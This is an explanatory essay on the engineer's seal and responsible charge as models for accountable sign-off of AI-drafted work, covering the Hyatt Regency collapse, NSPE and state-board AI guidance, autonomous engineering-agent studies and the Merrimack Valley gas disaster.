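# Engineer of record and responsible charge as models for accountable AI sign-off

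## What an engineer's seal means, and the Hyatt Regency collapse

In the United States, a professional engineer (PE) is someone licensed by a state to practise engineering. The drawings for a bridge or a hotel normally carry a PE's seal, an official stamp that, with a signature and date, marks the document as that engineer's responsibility. State law allows engineers to seal only work that was in their "responsible charge", which roughly means that they controlled the work while it was being done. Looking it over at the end does not count. The engineer in responsible charge of a project's engineering documents is the engineer of record. An engineer who seals work without having been in responsible charge of it, or who does the work badly enough, can lose their licence.

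Several authors and professional bodies now want a named professional to answer for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, much as an engineer answers for sealed work. Whether the engineer's seal is a good model depends on what it commits an engineer to and what happens to engineers who fail to meet that commitment.

### Boards, licences and seals

The United States has no national engineering licence. Each state and territory has a public licensing board that admits engineers, investigates complaints and imposes discipline. The boards are members of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing exams and publishes two templates, a Model Law for legislatures and Model Rules for boards. Neither has legal force until a state adopts it, and the wording varies a good deal between states.

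NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) treats a licence as a non-transferable privilege that a board grants to an individual based on education, experience and exam results. It defines engineering broadly, to include the design of products, machines, processes and systems as well as buildings, wherever the work needs engineering training and could affect public health, safety or welfare, but state laws exempt some of the engineering that companies do for themselves.

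The Model Law defines the seal only as "a symbol, image, or list of information". Its significance comes from the rules on when to use it. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) require engineers to seal, sign and date every final drawing, specification, report and calculation that they present to a client or a public agency. By doing so, they certify that they did the work themselves or had responsible charge of it. Drafts can go out unsealed if they carry a bold notice that they are preliminary. Two engineers can seal the same sheet if a note shows which subject each is responsible for. An engineer who signs digitally must have sole control of the signature, and any later change to the file must invalidate it, so the approval applies only to the exact version signed.

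Responsible charge itself gets a short definition in the Model Law, "direct control and personal supervision" of the work, and a longer one in the Model Rules. There, a document counts as prepared under an engineer's responsible charge only if the engineer can document four things:

- The client made the request directly to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervised the preparation and had input into it before it was complete.
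- The engineer reviewed the final document.
- The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes to it, and made them.

Reviewing the finished document satisfies one of the four conditions. An engineer who seals a document after only reviewing it is plan stamping, which means sealing work that he or she did not control or supervise. The Model Rules forbid this.

### How the states word it

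Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions*, the engineer in responsible charge is the engineer of record. To have the required degree of control, the engineer must either make the decisions that could affect public safety or approve them before anyone carries them out, and must weigh alternatives in doing so. The engineer need not be physically present if staff can reach them by email or video within a reasonable time. The engineer must also know the technical abilities of the people doing the work and be satisfied that they are good enough for it.

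A large project can have more than one engineer of record. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions Common to All Engineer’s Responsibility Rules* (1993), an engineer who takes on a specialty, such as one employed by a company that makes steel parts, can be a "delegated engineer" and is then the engineer of record for that portion only. Florida therefore lets a project divide the responsibility, as long as a licensed person is responsible for each portion.

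The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists the conduct by which engineers show supervision and control: they establish the methods and quality controls, talk to clients, review designs and calculations, correct errors and change documents. California's statute, as Public.Law reproduces it, instead emphasizes the engineer's own thinking. It defines responsible charge as "independent control and direction" of the work through initiative, skill and independent judgment. Like Florida's rule, it also states that the phrase does not refer to financial liability.

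That sentence separates who directed the engineering from who pays when it fails, and these are often different people. It does not excuse anyone from paying damages. After a bad design, a board can act against the engineer's licence. Separately, an injured person can sue for damages, but must prove that the engineer's negligence caused the injury. The engineer's employer may end up paying, because employers are generally liable in civil suits for what their employees do wrong at work, even if the owners did nothing wrong.

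Alabama's definition of responsible charge seems to contradict California's, but the practical difference is probably smaller than the wording suggests. In the Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Definitions* (2025), responsible charge means direct control, personal supervision of, "and legal responsibility for" the work. Under the same definitions, however, an engineer's certification is not a guaranty or warranty. By sealing, the engineer accepts responsibility for having met the definitions and the code of conduct. An Alabama engineer who seals careful work therefore does not promise to pay if the structure later fails.

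Boards can also discipline engineers without taking away their licences, through reprimands and fines. North Carolina's board can restrict the kinds of work an engineer may do, order more education or require them to resit an exam, according to NCDOT's *Ethics Program* (2026), a training course from the state's transport department.

### North Carolina's four tests, and why plan stamping fails them

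North Carolina's rule, rewritten in 2024, is about the clearest statement of the doctrine among the state rules quoted here. Before the change, an engineer could hold responsible charge only over his or her own employees. The new version drops the word "employee", so the people doing the work may be subcontractors. In *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, the board's counsel, S. Wesley Tripp, warned engineers not to read this as a relaxation. Employment had been a rough proxy for control, and engineers now have to show that they control the people doing the work.

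The rule asks for full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and then sets four tests.

The rule requires the engineer to "have and exercise" the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and in its final form. An engineer whose employer would overrule any rejection does not meet this requirement, and neither does one who could have stepped in at any point but never looked at the work.

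The engineer must be personally aware of the scope of the work, including its limitations and special requirements. A subordinate's awareness is not enough.

The engineer must be able to answer questions about the decisions made, in enough detail to show knowledge of the work and proficiency in it. Florida has a very similar test, and its rule adds that the engineer only has to show that he or she made the decisions and knew enough to make them, not defend them as if under cross-examination. Questions might cover the choice of materials, the method of analysis or the cost of the alternatives.

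Finally, the engineer must accept full responsibility for the work. The burden of proving responsible charge is on the engineer, who must keep the calculations, drawings and other records needed to show it if the board asks.

A conscientious plan stamper might receive a finished set of drawings from a designer at another firm, read them closely, find nothing wrong, and seal them. This engineer may sincerely accept responsibility, which meets the last test, but still fails the others. Nobody could have rejected the work in progress on the engineer's authority, because the engineer was not there at the time. The engineer knows only what the designer chose to include in the drawings about the site and the client. If asked why the designer picked this foundation over another, the engineer can reconstruct a reason, which may be right, but the designer made the decision.

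An engineer who simply stamps another person's design skips much of the work that the Model Rules require of a legitimate successor. The successor must perform all the professional services again, building a complete design file with calculations and research into the applicable codes, and making any necessary changes. Only non-professional work, such as the drafting, can be kept.

Tripp also reprints ten questions by a former board member, Stacey Smith, for engineers who are unsure whether they are in responsible charge. Several concern the people doing the work more than the work itself, such as whether the engineer trained them, is familiar with their capabilities and methods, and spent enough time during the work to understand the details. The assumption is that a supervisor who knows what mistakes a particular person tends to make will catch errors that a reader of the finished drawing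 will miss.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto a crowd. The hotel had been open for about a year. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement and standards agency, investigated. Its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reported 113 dead and 186 injured, though the Missouri courts later gave 114 dead. The accident was then the deadliest structural collapse in US history.

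The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. Each rested on three steel box beams laid crosswise, and a steel rod passed through each end of each beam, with a nut and washer underneath to hold the beam up. In the original design, each rod ran continuously from the roof through the fourth-floor beam and the second-floor beam. During construction, the steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, proposed replacing each rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam.

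The lobby was about 117 feet across, and each walkway crossed it in four spans of about 29 feet. Each span was 8.25 feet wide and designed to carry 100 pounds of people per square foot, or about 24,000 pounds. The span itself weighed a nominal 16,500 pounds, which brought the total to roughly 40,600 pounds. Each box beam carried half of the span on either side of it, equal to one full span, and split that load between its two ends. The connection at each end therefore had to hold about 20,300 pounds, or 20.3 kips (thousands of pounds), for its own walkway.

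With a continuous rod, each nut holds up only its own beam. The rod near the roof carries both walkways, but no single nut does. With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the fourth-floor *beam*, and the nut under that beam has to hold everything. The investigators' figures for the maximum design loads come out at almost exactly two to one:

| Design load (kips) | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
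|---|---|---|
| Nut under second-floor beam | about 20 | about 20 |
| Nut under fourth-floor beam | about 20 | about 41 |
| Rod between fourth floor and roof | about 41 | about 41 |

The change to the walkways' hanger rods is like two people hanging from one rope, and then the lower one letting go and grabbing the upper one's ankles. The rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's hands now hold two people.

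The Bureau's engineers found that the original detail would have had only about 60 percent of the strength that the city's building code required. As built, the figure was 31 percent, because the change of rods doubled the load that the connection had to carry while leaving its strength the same. The original arrangement was a serious breach of the code, but the engineers concluded that it would have held the load on the walkways that evening, which they estimated at 63 people.

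### Who was supposed to have checked

The structural engineering firm was G.C.E. International. Its president, Jack Gillum, sealed the structural drawings, so STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* describes him as the engineer of record. Daniel Duncan, also a licensed engineer, ran the project day to day under Gillum's supervision. The Missouri Court of Appeals' judgment on their appeal, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), gives the fullest account of what each of them did.

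Duncan testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens, to design the connection between rod and beam. This was common practice, and acceptable if the engineer's drawings made it clear. Duncan's drawings didn't make it clear, because they left out load figures that a fabricator would have needed and the connection looked finished. Havens reasonably assumed that the engineer had already designed it, so nobody calculated whether it would hold.

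There were several later chances to find this out. When Havens proposed the two-rod arrangement, Duncan approved it without the necessary calculations and, as the court read the evidence, assured the architect that it was safe. When the fabricator's shop drawings came back for review, a G.C.E. technician asked about the change, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of special connections like these, but Duncan did not make one. The federal investigators found review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect on those drawings, but no one had worked out the connection's design.

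Then part of the lobby roof fell in during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory, although it had checked only the roof steel.

### What the court decided

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in 1984. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and found Duncan and Gillum guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate to practise. The Court of Appeals upheld all three revocations but threw out one misconduct finding against Gillum, over the sham review of the atrium, because the board had never charged him with it.

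The court said that an engineer could let a fabricator design a connection but remained responsible for its adequacy, and that Duncan's reliance on others was no excuse. The engineers argued that such reliance was customary in the profession. The court answered that statute overrides custom, and that if Missouri wanted engineers to be able to rely on fabricators in this way, the legislature could allow it.

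Gillum's better argument was that he had no authority over Havens's employees and, as he testified, could not accept responsibility for people he could not direct. This is close to the principle behind responsible charge, that an engineer should not seal work he does not control. But Missouri's statute made the owner of a seal responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a signed and sealed disclaimer naming the parts he was not responsible for, and Gillum had attached none. He also had more power than he claimed, since Havens had to submit its drawings to his firm for approval and the firm could have refused them. The court's position, then, was that an engineer who lacks control over part of a project must either withhold his seal or disclaim that part.

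Gillum's personal share of the blame is harder to settle. The commission held him answerable for Duncan's failures, and also found him grossly negligent himself for sealing a key drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone had. According to an account reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1981 — July 17, Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse, Kansas City, MO — 114*, the conduct committee of his professional society rejected his argument that each person answered only for his own part, and wanted to expel him. The society's board decided that he was "vicariously responsible" but not grossly negligent, and suspended his membership for three years. The suspension did not affect his licence, which only the state could revoke.

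The judgment also distinguishes professional discipline from a suit for damages. The engineers complained that the commission had faulted them for specifying ordinary steel for the rods, when the rods had not broken. That might have been a good point in a suit for damages, where the plaintiff must show that the negligence caused the harm. The court held that it did not matter here because the purpose of discipline is to protect the public. The breach was complete once the defective design went into the building with the engineers' approval, and they were open to discipline "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". vLex's *Alternate Theories of Liability* records that plaintiffs suing engineers in Missouri have still cited *Duncan* for the idea that a seal by itself makes an engineer liable for damages. The case looks like weak support for that idea, since the judges firmly separated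 the two kinds of proceeding.

### Five features to look for elsewhere

The engineer's seal combines five things that a borrower could easily take separately.

1. There is a licence at stake. The signer can lose the right to practise the profession, which is a heavier loss than one job or one client.
2. The signer has control throughout the work, starting before the design is complete. Duncan and Gillum had this on paper and did not use it.
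3. The signer has the power to reject the work, in progress as well as at the end.
4. The signature is personal. It belongs to one identifiable human being, and a firm's name cannot replace it.
5. A board outside the signer's firm can impose discipline, and can do so before anyone has been hurt.

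## Sealing engineering work that AI has drafted

Sealing a design commits an engineer to several things, and the hardest to keep when AI does the drafting is control throughout the work. An engineer can now describe a project to a program and get back drawings, calculations and a written report, with most of the design decisions already made. Whether the engineer may seal the result depends on what counts as responsible charge.

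The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a Board of Ethical Review that publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to hypothetical cases, though the society has no power over licences. The board addressed AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

### The groundwater case

Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, has two jobs for Client W at a site that Engineer A has observed for over a year. One is a report on an organic contaminant, including an analysis of the groundwater data, and the other is a set of plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A is technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the supervisor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired. Engineer A therefore turns to AI for both jobs. The drafting software is new to the market, and Engineer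 A has not used it before.

Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for its phrasing in case the software had copied it. Engineer A gives the plans only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments to suit the site. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people wrote it. The plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

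The ethics board asked whether it was ethical to use AI for the report, whether it was ethical to use it for the design, and whether Engineer A had to tell the client.

The ethics board's answer on the report was "partly". Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, much as one would check an intern's draft, which kept the report under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's information without permission and had left out citations to technical sources. The board treated the upload as equivalent to publishing the information, apparently because the software was open-source. This reasoning seems confused, because an open-source program running on the engineer's own computer discloses nothing, while a closed commercial service may keep whatever its users type in.

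Using AI for the design was not unethical in itself, but sealing the result was, because Engineer A had not maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output. Engineer A's review was too shallow to catch the errors, and AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. Engineer A had also failed to direct the work. The ethics board expected an engineer to direct software as they would an intern, by setting guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenging the recommendations, and accepting the result only after understanding it.

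The ethics board found no obligation to disclose the use of AI unless the contract created one. It noted that no universal guideline required disclosure, and only advised engineers to consider it when AI plays a significant role. But earlier in the opinion, the board had reasoned that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, so the code's duty to give credit warranted telling the client. The conclusion seems to rest more on the lack of a rule than on that argument. Disclosure would not have made the seal on the plans proper, because telling a client that nobody directed the design doesn't put anyone in responsible charge of it.

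### From drafting software to AI

The ethics board drew on two older opinions about software. One of these, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System* (Case 90-6), had almost 35 years earlier allowed engineers to seal drawings that they, or people under their direction and control, had produced with computer-aided drafting and design software. It also warned that an engineer might trust the system enough to adopt a solution that he "has neither prepared nor fully understands".

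Much of Case 90-6 is about supervising people, because the ethics board used it to soften an unpopular earlier ruling, Case 86-2. In that case, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed plans that others prepared. He helped set the concept and design requirements and answered technical questions, but the firm had too many projects for him to check each design in detail. The board called this unethical, and read "direction and control" so strictly that an engineer would have had to do all the work personally before sealing it. Many engineers objected that the profession did not work this way. In 1990 the board agreed that the code should not set an impossible standard, and decided that the chief engineer could have sealed the plans if he had checked and reviewed them "in some detail".

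The chief engineer was involved in the designs but did not check them, whereas an engineer who receives a finished design from an AI system is more likely to check it without having been involved in producing it. Case 90-6 doesn't clearly permit sealing such a design either, since it says the engineer should direct and control the work as well as review it.

NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, deals with competence. A chemical engineer with no experience of designing facilities ordered a CD-ROM advertised as making highway design as easy as clicking a mouse, then started offering design services. The ethics board compared this to getting a certificate from a diploma mill. In Case 24-2, the board did not find incompetence, because Engineer A knew the field, but it repeated the principle that technology must not replace engineering judgment.

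In its position statement on responsible charge, which Case 24-2 quotes, NSPE expects the engineer to be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not qualify as responsible charge.

NSPE's ethics board reached a similar result in an opinion on underground utility lines. A public agency chose the repair method for each segment, hired a firm to draw up the plans, and asked the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified to design such repairs and had reviewed the drawings. The board still said the engineer should not seal them, because the agency had made the engineering decisions and had not provided the data on the lines' condition that the engineer would have needed to verify those decisions. If an AI system had made the decisions instead of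 the agency, the engineer would be in much the same position.

In Case 24-2, the ethics board did not apply this standard consistently. It relied on the definition to fault the plans but accepted the report largely because Engineer A had checked it well afterwards. The difference may be partly because Engineer A knew the site, had gathered the information and had refined the draft through several prompts. The board did not say whether an equally thorough check would have made the plans acceptable. Under the position statement it probably would not have, since Engineer A had taken so little part in the design before the software produced it.

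### What licensing boards ask for

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Engineers remain responsible for what they seal, should review AI outputs for accuracy and completeness, and should not use AI for work in which they lack competence. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate. An engineer could read the opinion as permission to get involved only after the AI has finished a draft, though the board asks for "oversight" as well as review.

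NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. It holds licensed professionals ultimately responsible for decisions and expects them to oversee all critical processes, independently check AI outputs, and document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind those outputs. NCEES asked its member boards to write their own guidelines or rules. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The letter describes the statement as guidance that is not part of Idaho law or rule.

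The *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) from North Carolina's licensing board are much stricter. They apply the state's general rule on responsible charge, which requires control over work in progress, to AI. Engineers may give an AI system only data that they have verified as accurate and complete. They must keep records of the inputs and outputs, the processing methods, their assessments of the AI tool and how they validated the results. An engineer without these records may be unable to prove responsible charge.

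Engineers must also be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". A reasonable reading is that the engineer must be able to reach the same result by conventional methods, including ordinary engineering software, and explain the steps. It is unclear how literally to take the requirement, but nobody could repeat a large simulation by hand, and engineers relied on such simulations long before AI could set them up.

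Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, gave a personal view of enforcement in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). Cornett thinks investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, used in the right way and under proper oversight, and should not treat its use as a fault in itself. Cornett also advises using AI for scheduling, summaries and other administrative tasks before using it on anything an engineer will seal.

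### Two systems that produce whole designs

Some systems now go well beyond drafting. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, connected nine AI agents, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, to standard engineering software and gave them one photograph of a steel bracket, with no drawings, measurements or description. The agents estimated the dimensions, inferred the type of steel, assumed that the bracket would hold up a shelf carrying 20 kg, and built a detailed computer model to calculate the stresses. After seven analyses they reported that the bracket was too weak, and tested a version twice as thick. The run took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar. Wilke estimates that the same work would take two to four days manually.

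Wilke then measured the real bracket. Its arms were 150 mm long, where the agents had estimated 125, and the steel was 3 mm thick instead of 2.5. One hole was 12.5 mm from the edge instead of the estimated 25. Five dimensions fell outside the agents' stated margin of error of ±15 percent.

These errors do not change the verdict. A longer arm increases the bending stress and thicker steel reduces it, so putting the measured values into Wilke's formula gives 400 megapascals instead of 480, still well above the allowable 133. The simple formula for how far the arm sags gives 7.5 mm either way, because the two errors cancel exactly. A reviewer who tested only the final answer could find it about right and never notice that the report had the bracket's dimensions wrong. The system's own checks missed the errors too. One agent compared the computer model with the photograph and passed it, but the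 wrong dimensions had come from that photograph.

A newer AI model might read the dimensions more accurately, but no model can determine the load from a photograph, because the photograph doesn't show what the owner intends to put on the shelf. The system calculated that the bracket is safe up to about 4.7 kg, so it would be fine for a few paperbacks.

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, used AI to design the floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model ran a chain of conventional programs that found an efficient shape, adjusted the sizes of its parts and simulated the wind and waves. When a calculation failed or a design broke a limit, the system changed the settings and tried again. The AI design used 8.1 percent less steel per megawatt than TuQiang, a design that more than 200 researchers and engineers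 had developed over two years, and its estimated cost was 8.1 percent lower.

The China Classification Society, which certifies marine structures, approved the design in principle after three rounds of questions and some refinements. The approval covers only the concept, and people still have to do the detailed design. Yu and colleagues also take the approval as proof that their automated reviewer, a program that scores candidate designs, can predict a regulator's judgment. One success is weak evidence for this. They submitted only their highest-scoring candidate, so nobody knows how many others above the passing score would have failed. Steel use and cost also make up 55 percent of the score.

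In both papers, an engineer still signs the work. Wilke argues that a registered engineer must personally certify the analysis, however accurate the system is, because certification carries personal legal and professional liability. Yu and colleagues want the engineer who submits the design to keep "ultimate accountability". Their system lets experts inspect and adjust the work between phases but doesn't require it. These arrangements establish who is accountable for a design, but they don't ensure that this person controlled it.

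### AI as an engineer in training

Wilke treats each agent as an "engineer in training", capable and diligent but inexperienced, who improves as the supervising engineer corrects the work. The corrections go into the agent's stored instructions, for example as a rule to prefer the measured value when a similar photograph comes up. Wilke ran only one cycle and does not claim to have shown that the agents improve over repeated cycles.

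The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that AI "cannot be held accountable" or replace a professional engineer's judgment. This is a good reason not to let AI sign anything, but a weaker objection to comparing AI with a trainee who drafts work for an engineer to seal. The seal makes the supervising engineer responsible whoever did the drafting, so the public never relied mainly on the trainee's accountability.

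A more serious difference is how well the supervisor knows the source of the draft. Under Florida's rule, supervisors are expected to know their trainees' abilities, which they learn over months of working together. Engineer A had never used the drafting software before. Even if an engineer knows a system well, some of that knowledge can become outdated when the vendor replaces the underlying model. Cornett's advice to boards, "supervise your intern, monitor your AI", sensibly treats the two differently.

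But even if AI were exactly like a trainee, Wilke's workflow would still have a problem. Wilke defines autonomous modelling as running without human intervention at intermediate steps, with professional sign-off on the final output. An engineer would normally supervise a trainee at those intermediate steps. If a human trainee went from the photograph to the finished report alone, and the licensed engineer saw nothing until then, NSPE's definition would rule out the seal however careful the review was, because it excludes review without involvement regardless of who prepared the documents.

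### How much involvement is enough

NSPE's definition doesn't require engineers to do the drafting or the arithmetic themselves. They could set the constraints beforehand, check intermediate steps, or make independent calculations, though some of these are better evidence of control than others.

Setting constraints involves engineering decisions. For the wind foundation, configuring the software and calibrating the automated reviewer took about three person-months. Case 90-6 suggests that setting constraints is not enough by itself, since the chief engineer in Case 86-2 had helped set the design requirements and the ethics board still expected him to review the plans in detail.

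Checks at intermediate steps come closest to what North Carolina's rule describes, an engineer who uses the authority to change or reject work in progress. The bracket would need only a few checks. After the agents estimated the dimensions, the engineer could measure the bracket and correct their estimates. Before the analysis, the engineer could ask the owner about the load and look at how the bracket was fixed to the wall. The work might then take an afternoon instead of 22 minutes, but that is still much less than two days. The wind-turbine system already has suitable stopping points, and would fit the definition much better if an engineer had to approve the work at each of them.

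The value of an independent calculation depends on which inputs and methods it shares with the original. Recalculating the bracket's stress from the agents' dimensions takes a minute and could expose a software fault, but it would repeat the wrong length and thickness. A calculation from the engineer's own measurements could catch both kinds of error. An independent calculation for the wind foundation would probably require a second team, or at least different simulation software. The classification society's questions are useful scrutiny, but they don't give the submitting engineer control of the design.

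An engineer who comes in only at the end may still be able to seal the design legitimately by performing all the professional services again, as NCEES's Model Rules require of a successor engineer. The AI's draft might speed this up, but the repeated work would use up much of the time that drafting with AI had saved.

The profession could also come to require less involvement from the engineer who seals a design. In 1990 the ethics board relaxed its standard because the code had to reflect "generally prevailing practices". If most engineers come to seal AI designs after one careful review at the end, someone will make the same argument again. That argument would be a risky defence before a licensing board, as the Hyatt Regency engineers found when they argued that they had followed customary practice.

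## Extending licensure to gas utilities and software

The rules on responsible charge matter only where the law requires a seal, and much American engineering doesn't need one. Cars and dishwashers, for example, are usually designed by the manufacturer's own engineers, whom state laws generally don't require to be licensed. Most AI systems are also built in-house, so making licensed professionals accountable for AI would mean extending licensure to work it mostly doesn't cover. Massachusetts did this for gas utilities after a disaster, while Texas and NCEES had much less success with software.

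### The industrial exemption

An industrial exemption is a provision of state law that lets companies use unlicensed engineers for specified work, such as engineering their own products or facilities. According to NSPE's *After Tragedy, Calls to End License Exemption*, 53 states and territories allow licensing exemptions in some form. Some states extend them to public utilities.

The case for the exemption is partly that people who buy manufactured products need licensing less than people who hire engineers directly. Someone who hires an engineer to design a house can't easily judge the engineer's competence, and a licence helps. Someone who buys a dishwasher deals with a company, which can be liable for defects whoever designed it, and which can test prototypes before selling any machines. Many products come from large teams, so there may be no single engineer who controlled the whole design.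 Requiring a licensed engineer for every routine drawing would also take time and money.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, objected in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) that the licensure exemption often creates a loophole, because a utility need not use an engineer at all. NSPE campaigns against exemptions, but it does not claim that licensing would prevent every accident or that unlicensed engineers are incompetent. NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) urges all qualified engineers to get a licence even where the law exempts them.

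A licence also gives an employed engineer stronger grounds for objecting to a design than an unlicensed colleague has. Licensed engineers have duties to the public that their employer cannot waive, and they can lose their licence if they give in to pressure.

The argument from testing is weak for utilities. A carmaker can crash a prototype, but a gas company can fully test a plan for replacing a main only on the system that heats people's homes.

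### What went wrong in the Merrimack Valley

On 13 September 2018, fires and explosions broke out across Lawrence, Andover and North Andover in Massachusetts. They killed an 18-year-old, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The NTSB traced them to a work plan that omitted a step.

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, was replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. Regulator stations cut the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5 before the gas entered the mains and homes. Each station had two regulators in series, the second as a backup. Each regulator measured the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line, and opened wider if the pressure fell.

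At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines were still attached to the cast-iron main. When a crew about half a mile away cut that main off, the pressure inside it dropped. Both regulators opened fully to restore the pressure, but the high-pressure gas flowed into the pipes still in use instead. The backup regulator didn't help because it was also measuring pressure in the abandoned main.

The crew had followed its instructions. Columbia Gas had prepared a work package for each planned construction activity, but none for moving the sensing lines to the new main.

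People at the company knew about the danger. NiSource had warned in a 2015 notice that isolating a sensing line could lead to a "catastrophic event", but the notice's precautions applied only to digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, and this work was more than 2,000 feet away. In 2016 a construction leader on the project emailed a colleague that the lines would eventually be moved, but the colleague later left the company. The city then held up the project for more than a year, during which almost all the project staff changed. NiSource listed the delay as a contributing factor. The NTSB disagreed, because the plan had never included moving the lines and would have caused the same accident two years earlier.

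### Three approvals, and nobody in responsible charge

The field engineer who developed the plan had a degree in mechanical engineering and about a year's experience when he was assigned to the project. He had an engineer-in-training certificate but not yet enough experience to sit the PE exam. In an affidavit, he said he had discussed sensing lines with the department that maintained the regulator stations, and afterward believed that the engineering department had nothing more to do.

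His supervisor, the manager of field engineering and the director of field engineering all had to sign off on the project. The supervisor and the director were licensed PEs, but none of the three evaluated every step of the plan. The supervisor told investigators that he did not "look at every single step of the process" on every project, and the director expected the supervisor and the field engineer to make sure the plan was safe. On three separate dates, engineering and construction staff also signed off on reviews meant to catch conflicts and omissions. The department that maintained the regulators did not take part because its signature was optional.

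The NTSB found that neither licensed engineer was in responsible charge of the project. The law didn't require anyone to be, since Massachusetts exempted utilities and the plans needed no seal. Named people at Columbia Gas therefore approved a plan that none of them had fully read. Two of them had licences they could lose, but the approvals lacked the control over the work that is part of an engineer's seal.

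In November 2018 the NTSB judged that a review by all departments, together with a PE's seal of approval, would probably have caught the omission. This seems plausible, but the departmental review alone might have been enough. The sensing lines did not appear on the digital maps or station drawings available to the field engineer, though they were in paper records and known to the maintenance staff. A licensed engineer who only read the finished plan could easily have found nothing wrong with it. Even without the missing information, an engineer in responsible charge should have asked how the regulators would measure the pressure once the old main was gone.

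The NTSB found that weak engineering management caused the accident and that inadequate protection against excess pressure contributed to it. It recommended that federal rules require protection that no single mistake or equipment failure can defeat. The Merrimack Valley afterward got a high-pressure system, in which every customer has a separate regulator with its own safety device. This equipment can protect a house even when the work plan is wrong. The NTSB had investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso in 1977.

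### What Massachusetts and other states did

In November 2018 the NTSB recommended that Massachusetts end its exemption for public utility work and require a PE's seal on utilities' engineering drawings. Less than seven weeks later, on 31 December, the governor signed a law requiring a PE's stamp on plans for gas distribution work that could pose a material risk to public safety. The state's Department of Public Utilities decides which work meets that standard. The law is narrower than the recommendation because it covers only gas companies, but the NTSB accepted it.

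From January 2019, NiSource's own rules also required a PE's seal on plans for "complex" projects at all its subsidiaries. The definition includes new mains with more than two connections to existing pipes and jobs that need a temporary bypass, so it would have covered the project that went wrong. NiSource left out routine work because sealing every standard design would have delayed the change.

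The NTSB then asked every other state with an exemption for gas projects to remove it. NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020) describes letters to 31 governors asking for an update within 90 days, while the corrected version of the NTSB's report lists 34 states. Elsewhere, NSPE counts only 16 states that exempt public utilities, perhaps because it reads the statutes differently. New York had a bill pending when the NTSB reported. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and each legislature decides whether to make them. Representative Seth Moulton of Massachusetts urged Congress to help end utility exemptions, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* pointed out that states have traditionally regulated local gas companies.

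Some utilities resisted licensure. Commenting on rules that Massachusetts proposed, the American Public Gas Association (APGA, 2019), which represents publicly owned gas systems, agreed that people with the right knowledge and skills should review drawings that affect safety, but denied that a PE licence was the only way to verify those skills. The accident partly supports this argument, since two licensed engineers approved the plan and missed the problem, but it does not justify keeping the old system unchanged. Whatever qualification a state accepts, someone still needs to control the work and have the authority to stop it.

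### Licensing software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The idea was not popular with practitioners, according to Hadley's *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022).

David Parnas, a computer scientist and licensed engineer in Canada, was one of the best-known advocates of licensing software engineers. Parnas argued that software can endanger the public just as a bridge can, so the people who write it should meet the standards that other engineers meet. Parnas also believed that every software engineer should have a core of knowledge, including mathematics and systematic design methods, that changes much more slowly than programming languages do. A licence would set a minimum standard, as it does in other branches of engineering, but would not guarantee good work.

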